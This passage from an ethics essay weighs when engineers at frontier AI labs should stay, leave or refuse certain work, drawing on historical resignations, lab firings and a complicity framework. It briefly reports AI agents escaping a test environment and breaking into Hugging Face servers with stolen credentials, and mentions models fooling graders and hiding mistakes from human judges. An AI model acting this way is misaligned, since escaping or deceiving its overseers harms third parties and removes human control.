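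Rotblat's influence came later, through the Pugwash Conferences, which he helped to found in 1957. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met there to discuss disarmament, and their meetings helped prepare the way for treaties such as the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests. Rotblat and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Having left the project surely gave him some moral authority, but it wasn't essential for this kind of influence, since Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos until the war ended, also worked effectively for the test ban.

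In 1985 the US government invited David Parnas, a leading software engineer, to join a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas had no objection to military work and had advised the US Navy for years, but he concluded that nobody could trust the shield's software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. He resigned after the first meeting and explained his reasons in eight short essays. Some scientists told him that the programme would at least pay for useful research, but he thought it was wrong to take money for a goal they knew they couldn't reach.

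The panel carried on without Parnas and reported that the software was feasible if the system were less centralised. The government never deployed the shield Reagan had described. Cost, technical trouble and the end of the Cold War are enough to explain this without crediting Parnas. But he did give politicians and journalists a technical argument that other experts could check.

### Google's weapons pledge

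Google's staff have a better claim to have changed a project. In 2017 the company began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking it to stop, and about a dozen later resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google had wanted the work but decided to give it up within two months of the letter, so the protest was almost certainly the main reason for the decision.

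The Pentagon found other contractors, and the project led to the Maven Smart System, the platform behind the strike on the school at Minab. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, and two of its senior executives argued that democracies should lead in AI. The protesters therefore changed Google's conduct for several years without changing what the military could do. A consequentialist may think they achieved little, but under the cooperation framework they achieved something important, because for a time thousands of engineers didn't have to help with work they thought was wrong.

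The staff were also in a strong position because they were numerous and hard to replace, and the contract was tiny compared with Google's other business. Protesters who ask for more, or who have less support, are easier to dismiss. In April 2024 Google fired 28 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Microsoft later fired protesters too.

### Resignations at the AI labs

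OpenAI had lost about half of its safety-focused staff by August 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling future AI, said when he left that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for more powerful AI, left that October, partly because of limits on what he could publish. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former senior employee as saying that another safety leader, who had since been reassigned, was at one point the only one "empowered at all".

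This supports Rogero's view that safety staff had little power there. It doesn't show that leaving gave them more power. Leike did continue his work at Anthropic, however, so the departures moved some safety research from one lab to another.

Departing staff did win one clear change. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign. Within days of the report, the company dropped the demand and released former employees from their promises. The next month 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details.

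In 2025, former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, used an open letter and a court brief that Fortune describes to oppose the company's plan to end its non-profit parent's control. OpenAI later kept the non-profit formally in charge. The former employees may have helped, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block the plan and were negotiating with the company.

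The departures of February 2026 had less visible results, and it is hard to point to anything the labs changed because of them. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures across three labs in a week, including his. KFGO reports that a researcher left OpenAI because its new advertising could manipulate users, and explained why in The New York Times. OpenAI also fired a safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotic chat. It accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Coxon's resignation in September drew public agreement from colleagues who stayed, which at least helped outsiders learn what people inside believed.

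### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 tried to change the industry without leaving it. They warned that society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create ways to deliberately pace AI development. The letter eventually had 1,224 signers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

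The letter has affected how people talk. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, and the labs have kept releasing stronger models.

It is less clear that the staff caused this. Amodei signed the letter himself, so it doesn't show that employees overcame a reluctant boss. The signatories also asked for an option to slow down, not for anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easy for a company to endorse. Karnofsky could cite it as proof that insiders are listened to, and Elmore could answer that they are listened to because they ask for what their employers can accept. Even so, a thousand people who build these systems have told governments that the danger is real, and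 outsiders could not have done so with the same authority.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined "pacing", one of the signers' key terms. OpenAI dismissed her about two months later, along with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, OpenAI said the three had broken policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

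In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, with Korbak as its technical contact. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

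Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone would have to guess what was allowed. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

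Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true, if the company enforced a written rule that its staff had long treated as flexible. A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*.

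Whoever is right, a cautious colleague would now hesitate to contact an outside evaluator. In their letter, the three had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four monitors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI had made the promise before the dismissals, so the letter didn't prompt it, though it may have made the promise harder to break.

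### What a person who stays needs

A consequentialist who stays needs a real prospect of influence, large enough to outweigh both the harm her work does and the good she could do elsewhere. She should be able to name a decision she might change, because a vague hope of later influence doesn't justify work that adds to the danger in the meantime. Judging by past cases, staff succeed when many of them act together and the company loses little by giving way. An engineer who hopes to stop a flagship release by herself should assume that she will probably fail.

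The cooperation framework also limits how an engineer may use her influence. Watt thinks a bystander does wrong if he urges a gunman to aim for the legs, because he intends a smaller wrong. An engineer who can't stop a reckless release but persuades her managers to run half of the missing tests is in a different position. Running a safety test, unlike shooting someone in the legs, is good, and she can want the tests without wanting the release. She would be closer to the bystander if she urged the lab to release a less dangerous model that was still too dangerous.

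She must also consider scandal, since a respected researcher's presence makes the lab look trustworthy. Carlsmith tried to prevent this by publishing exactly how far he disagreed with his employer. An engineer who shares his fears but keeps quiet improves the company's reputation without warning the public.

Under role morality, an engineer may leave decisions to her managers only if they hear what she knows, so she needs to be free to speak. A lab that punishes people for reporting dangers therefore weakens her excuse for following its instructions. Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed that the company must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but that he can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he found he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave. Korbak and his colleagues show why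 such terms should be in writing, and why they should cover speaking to outside evaluators as well as to the public.

An engineer who stays needs to decide in advance what would make her leave, because her judgement may change with her surroundings. Karnofsky says that if he ran a lab, he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it wanted to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he doesn't say how he would recognise it. Neither view helps an engineer much, because she needs a test she can apply long before the evidence is so alarming.

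A reader of Elmore's post suggested announcing yellow lines, at which a person would seriously reconsider staying, and red lines, at which she would leave. For the reinforcement learning engineer, a yellow line might be a year in which she can't name one decision she helped make safer. A red line might be that the lab hides a dangerous test result from its assessors, or releases a model after its own safety team has said no. Rotblat had a test of this kind, because he joined to beat Germany to the bomb and could find out whether Germany was building one. If she reaches a red line, she should publish her reasons, as Parnas did, as fully as she can without revealing anything dangerous.

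## Which contributions a conscientious researcher could defend

An engineer who has decided when she would leave a lab must still decide what to work on until then. One of her colleagues may be making the next model learn faster, while another looks for ways the current model deceives its users. They have the same employer, but they don't contribute equally to whatever wrong it does.

### Degrees of complicity

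In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin developed a way to compare such contributions. They began with humanitarian problems, such as aid workers having to deal with militias. On their account, a person is complicit if they knowingly contribute to a wrong that someone else commits, whether or not they share its purpose. People who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it (Lepora and Goodin 2017, a short summary of the book).

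*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide, sets out their formula for how much blame a helper deserves:

*blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)*

Responsibility depends on how freely the helper acts and how much she knows. Badness is the seriousness of the main wrong. Contribution depends mostly on how central, close and reversible her help is. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility, so he deserves no blame. An engineer who hates what her lab is doing scores zero for shared purpose, but she may still deserve blame for her contribution.

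Because the formula multiplies badness by contribution, a tiny part in a catastrophe can be worse than a large part in a petty fraud. For example, an engineer who makes a contribution of 0.01 to a catastrophe with a badness of 1,000 scores 10, while one who makes a contribution of 0.5 to a fraud with a badness of 10 scores 5.

The second half of the formula leaves out the badness of the wrongdoing, so wanting a petty theft to succeed seems to add as much blame as wanting a massacre to. The formula also treats a shared purpose as adding to the blame, whereas Liguori thought it made the act impermissible. The formula is therefore better for comparing helpers than for deciding what nobody may do.

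Lepora and Goodin's most useful addition is reversibility. An engineer can stop maintaining a lab's servers at any time but can't take back a faster training method after publishing it. Lepora and Goodin also count as a contribution help that would have been essential only if events had gone differently. A back-up assassin contributes to a murder even if the first assassin succeeds, and a replaceable engineer may contribute in much the same way.

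Lepora and Goodin think complicity can be the right choice overall. An aid worker who supplies a warlord to reach starving people does something wrong, but letting them starve would be worse. Lepora and Goodin would rather admit the wrong than deny it "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure". Catholic moralists would say that a helper with a proportionate reason does nothing wrong.

The difference affects what she owes afterwards. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the account to doctors at fertility clinics that push costly extra treatments with little evidence behind them. A complicit doctor always has something to answer for, but whether she is to blame overall depends on how she responds. She might challenge the clinic, reduce her own part, or openly justify her part while raising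 concerns, but a token gesture isn't enough. A doctor who never offers the treatments but silently lets colleagues do so also has some responsibility to act. Similarly, an engineer who moves to a lab's safety team isn't entitled to ignore what her old team is doing.

### Six kinds of work

The judgments below assume that a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, that she doesn't share her lab's haste, and that the lab hasn't shown the danger would be just as high if it waited.

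| Work | Cooperation framework | Consequentialism | Role morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving training methods | Takes part in the wrong, or comes very close | Harmful, unless her lab's lead makes everyone safer | A manager's instructions don't excuse it |
| Making models cheaper to run | Remote if it serves customers, close if it serves training | Often harmful, because the savings speed up training | Acceptable once she knows where the savings go |
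| Testing for dangerous abilities | Easy to justify | Good if the results can change a decision | Acceptable if she can report freely |
| Interpretability and alignment research | Justified if it reduces the danger | Depends on how the lab uses the results | Acceptable if she is frank about its limits |
| Safeguards and security | Easy to justify | Nearly always good | Acceptable if she reports weaknesses |
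| Preparing a release | Wrong if the release is wrong | Little effect if she is easy to replace | Acceptable only after proper checks |

Improving training methods is the hardest of these contributions to defend, because the reinforcement learning (RL) engineer is directly helping to build the dangerous system. Her improvements also outlast the model she makes them for. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how the Chinese lab Moonshot AI made its latest model by giving an older one, Kimi K3, much more RL across hundreds of kinds of task. Its engineers reworked the whole process so that "each increment of RL compute delivers stable, predictable returns". The lab can reuse such a process for later models, and engineers who leave can take what they learned to a rival.

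An engineer who makes models cheaper to run reduces customers' bills, but she can also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model has to attempt a huge number of tasks during training. Moonshot lists faster running among the improvements that made its training possible. Under the cooperation framework, she is judged leniently if she works on a product for customers and others reuse her code for training, but a consequentialist counts the faster training whatever she meant the code for. She should at least find out who will use it. If she is making a small translation model run on cheap phones, the work is easy to defend, because it probably contributes little to the next frontier model and helps people who can't afford better a lot.

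Tests for dangerous abilities are valuable only if someone can still act on the results. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly examined how well Kimi K3 could hack. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. An alarming result in those eleven days could have changed the plan.

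Remmelt Ellen warns in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that discovering a risky ability can inspire colleagues to build it. That is a good reason to restrict who sees the details, but not to stop looking. A tester should worry more if her results have never delayed anything, because the company may be ignoring her reports while citing them in its publicity.

Protecting a model's weights from thieves is easy to defend, even for someone who thinks the lab is reckless. A night guard at a badly run chemical plant keeps poison away from people who would use it deliberately, and he makes none himself. Safeguards against misuse are slightly more complicated because they may persuade the lab to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. Building them is still defensible if they work. But if the engineer knows that users can easily get around them and lets her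 managers believe otherwise, she is helping to deceive the people who decide whether to release the model.

Consequentialism and the cooperation framework differ most clearly on preparing a release. Suppose a launch manager's job is to publish the weights, and she knows that the lab has skipped an important test. If she refuses, a colleague will publish them the same afternoon. A consequentialist may conclude that refusing would achieve almost nothing, though it might be worth trying if it could embarrass the lab into running the test. Under the cooperation framework, she would be carrying out the wrongful release herself, so being easy to replace is no defence. That seems the better verdict, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public, and the last person who can notice a missing test has a duty to say so.

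### What Moonshot left out

Moonshot's engineers limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company introduced in October 2026. Moonshot said it would publish the model's weights by 4 November. It had removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

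*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's tests of how well its models could exploit real software flaws. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points the new model would have gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth.

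Attackers lost even less than that, because a rival open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts denied them only 4.8 points beyond what they could already get. A consequentialist could fairly call this a small benefit. But without the cuts, Moonshot would have given attackers the best open hacking tool of the three, and its engineers had good reason not to.

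The cuts also have to survive attempts to undo them, because anyone who downloads the weights and has enough computing power could try to teach the model the missing material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing dangerous material before a model's initial training made the model more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best safeguards added later did. Moonshot's case is probably weaker, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model that could already hack fairly well.

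The engineers who removed the material can easily defend that work. It doesn't excuse everything they and their colleagues did, because the released model still solves more than twice as many hacking tasks as the old one. To justify the rest, they would need to point to the benefits. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a real benefit, though attackers can use the same model to find flaws before the owners fix them.

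### Safety work that improves the product

The alignment researcher's position is harder to judge when her work makes a model both safer and easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, a program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training rewards the model for giving the preferred kind of answer.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI from 2017, was trying to make AI safer. He expected that aligning powerful AI would involve people judging a model's actions, and that this would eventually fail because some bad actions look good. But most researchers thought even the basic method was impractical, so he set out to show it worked before tackling the harder problems. By 2019 his colleagues had applied it to language models, and others at OpenAI later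 used it in products, including ChatGPT in late 2022.

One critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic compared the effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capability research. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought training the model to copy good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. His wild guess was that he was among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not the top ten, and that he had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

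On the invented figures used earlier for the lab engineer, three days of acceleration would add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of extinction, or 80,000 expected deaths. Christiano's work would have had to lower the chance by more than that to do good overall. This is plausible, because so much later alignment research depends on the method. But he thinks other people would have developed RLHF sooner or later. If so, his work brought forward both the benefits and the harm, and he can't take full credit for the benefits while discounting the harm.

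Some people reject the defence that a safety project advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. *A note about differential technological development* is sceptical of this defence, arguing that safety research needs time as well as effort. If a problem takes ten years to solve because each step depends on the last, hiring more people won't make it faster. A project that saves a safety team a lot of work but brings powerful AI two years closer could then do more harm than good.

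Wei Dai makes a related argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He arrived at it while wondering why Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic had made him uneasy. Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders, who are unlikely to release a model until someone appears to have solved them. Others are so obscure that leaders will release the model anyway. A researcher who solves an obvious problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the obscure ones. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem obvious is almost as good as solving it.

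One reader doubted that leaders wait for anything. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If labs release models whatever problems remain, solving an obvious problem makes the released model safer without bringing the release forward. Dai's argument is therefore strongest where a lab or a regulator would wait, and the law Amodei proposed would make waiting more likely. But a lab that waits until it has solved the problems it can see is also less reckless, so its researchers have less wrongdoing to be complicit in.

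Another reader worried less about timing than about safety work that makes the obscure problems worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. A model rewarded for pleasing human judges may learn to hide its mistakes from them. Christiano accepts that RLHF can produce behaviour that only looks good, but he thinks this gives researchers realistic cases of the problem to study. A third reader complained that fear of advancing capabilities had kept people from trying concrete alignment ideas.

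Nurses who give clean needles to people who inject drugs face a similar charge of complicity. *An ethical defense of safer supply* discusses this charge using the philosopher Gregory Mellema's view that people can be complicit in a harm by enabling it, making it more likely or condoning it. It cites the philosophers Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino, who argue that needle exchanges do none of these things, at least if drug use is wrong because of the harm it causes. An alignment researcher can make the same argument if her work makes a catastrophe less likely and she doesn't defend the lab's haste.

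The comparison fails if the lab responds to her success by going faster. Suppose her method halves the danger of each model, and the lab then releases three models in the time it would have taken to release one. The total danger is then about one and a half times what it was. So whether she limits the wrong or contributes to it depends on how her managers use her results. She limits it if they would have released the model at the same time without her, or if her findings can persuade them to stop. If they use her method to justify releasing models faster, she contributes to the wrong even though she means to limit it.

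A researcher can make it somewhat harder for anyone to use her method as an excuse by telling managers, outside assessors and the public which failures it can't detect. She can also choose projects that are more useful for detecting deceptive output than for making a model pleasant to talk to.

### Conditions for defensible capability work

Under the cooperation framework, an engineer can defend capability work only if she meets two conditions, whatever the work's benefits. She must not take part in the wrong itself, for example by training a system that the lab has no right to build. She also must not want the careless part of the lab's plan or depend on it for her pay.

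A consequentialist would require that an engineer's work do more good than harm, after allowing for whoever would have replaced her, and at least as much good as the best other job she could realistically get. A strict consequentialist would drop the conditions about taking part and intention. It is safer to keep them, because an optimistic engineer can easily change the result of the calculation.

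An engineer who relies on role morality has good reason to leave the decision to others only if someone other than her managers can examine the danger and object to it, and if she is free to tell that person what she knows.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, her contribution should also be reversible where possible. A lab can withdraw a model that it keeps on its own servers. If the lab is about to publish the weights or the method, she needs a stronger reason to contribute, and should press the lab to leave out the most dangerous parts. Stanbury and colleagues add the condition that she do something about whatever wrong remains, even if she has a good reason for taking part.

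### One engineer's job offer

Suppose Nadia writes scheduling software for hospitals and a frontier lab offers her a job on its reinforcement learning team. The job would triple her pay, with a bonus if the next model comes out by April. She puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and thinks this lab is a little more careful than its rivals.

Nadia first finds out what she would actually do, because job titles can mislead. Ellen once complained to 80,000 Hours about a software job it had listed on a lab's human data team. 80,000 Hours removed the listing because the work looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. Nadia's future colleagues tell her that she would spend half her time making training faster and half repairing graders that the model has learned to fool.

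An engineer considering a job at a frontier AI lab thinks it would be wrong for the lab to train a much stronger model before it can control the current one. Her work on faster training would contribute to that. The hiring manager says that a failed safety test delayed the last release by five weeks. This is good evidence that the lab isn't indifferent to danger, but the lab kept training the next model during the delay.

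The bonus is easier to deal with. It might depend on the lab skipping a test, so she asks for a fixed sum instead, and the manager agrees. The lab also confirms in writing that she may speak to its outside assessors. Because it keeps its models on its own servers, the lab could withdraw one that turned out to be dangerous, but not a training method that her colleagues had taken to other companies.

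A non-profit that tests AI models has also offered her a job at about her present salary. Suppose, again with invented figures that already account for whoever would do the work in her place, that a year at the non-profit would lower the chance of extinction by 2 in 10 million. A year spent only on faster training would raise it by 3 in 10 million. A year spent only on repairing graders would lower it by 4 in 10 million by making the model more honest, but raise it by 1 in 10 million by improving the product.

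The lab's offer is half of each, so the good and the harm cancel out:

(3 + 1 − 4) ÷ 2 = 0

The non-profit job would save an expected 1,600 lives. Repairing graders full time would save 2,400, so Nadia asks the lab for that instead. The manager likes the idea but won't promise it for more than six months, after which Nadia would have to work wherever the team needed her. She would then probably end up speeding up training, so she turns the lab down and joins the non-profit.

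If the lab had put the promise in writing, she could have defended accepting. Her work would have helped make a product that pays for the next model, but it wouldn't have built that model's new abilities, and it would have reduced the danger. She would still have had to tell the assessors frankly what the repaired graders missed. But a small error in the numbers could change the conclusion. If grader repair lowered the chance of extinction by only 2 in 10 million, the non-profit would be the better choice even with the promise.

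Nadia's estimate of the danger matters more than anything she negotiated. If she had honestly put the risk at 0.1%, and the lab took sensible precautions, she could reasonably have thought the lab was entitled to build the next model. She would then not have been taking part in a wrong by working on faster training, and she could have accepted the original job without the bonus.

### The strict view and the permissive view

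Some people think no capability work at a frontier lab is currently defensible. Joe Rogero calls helping with it one of the gravest mistakes a person can make. His view holds even if catastrophe isn't certain, as long as the danger is serious, waiting would reduce it, and keeping out people who are more careless doesn't justify taking part. Anyone who accepts these three claims should refuse to improve a frontier lab's training methods.

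The strict view is harder to extend to all capability work. An engineer who makes a translation model run on cheap phones is doing capability work, and so is one who makes an old model better at reading X-rays. A strict critic can condemn them only by also assuming that their work mostly ends up helping to build the next frontier model, through shared methods or the money it earns. That may be true at a lab that puts nearly everything into frontier models, but it isn't true everywhere.

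At the other extreme, some people think most capability work is permissible. One reader of Ellen's post argued that a worried person probably does good by taking even a capability job at a major lab, because otherwise someone less worried would do the work about as well. This argument holds only if nearly all of the person's work would otherwise be done by someone else, which is unusual in ordinary job markets, and if the person stays worried among colleagues who mostly aren't.

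The permissive view has better support if the danger is very small, as Yann LeCun estimates. For an engineer who accepts his estimate, improving a model is much like improving any other powerful software. She would still have to avoid building it to manipulate lonely people or to pick bombing targets carelessly, but she wouldn't need a special justification for making it more capable. An engineer who puts the danger at 10% can't use LeCun's conclusion to defend the same work.
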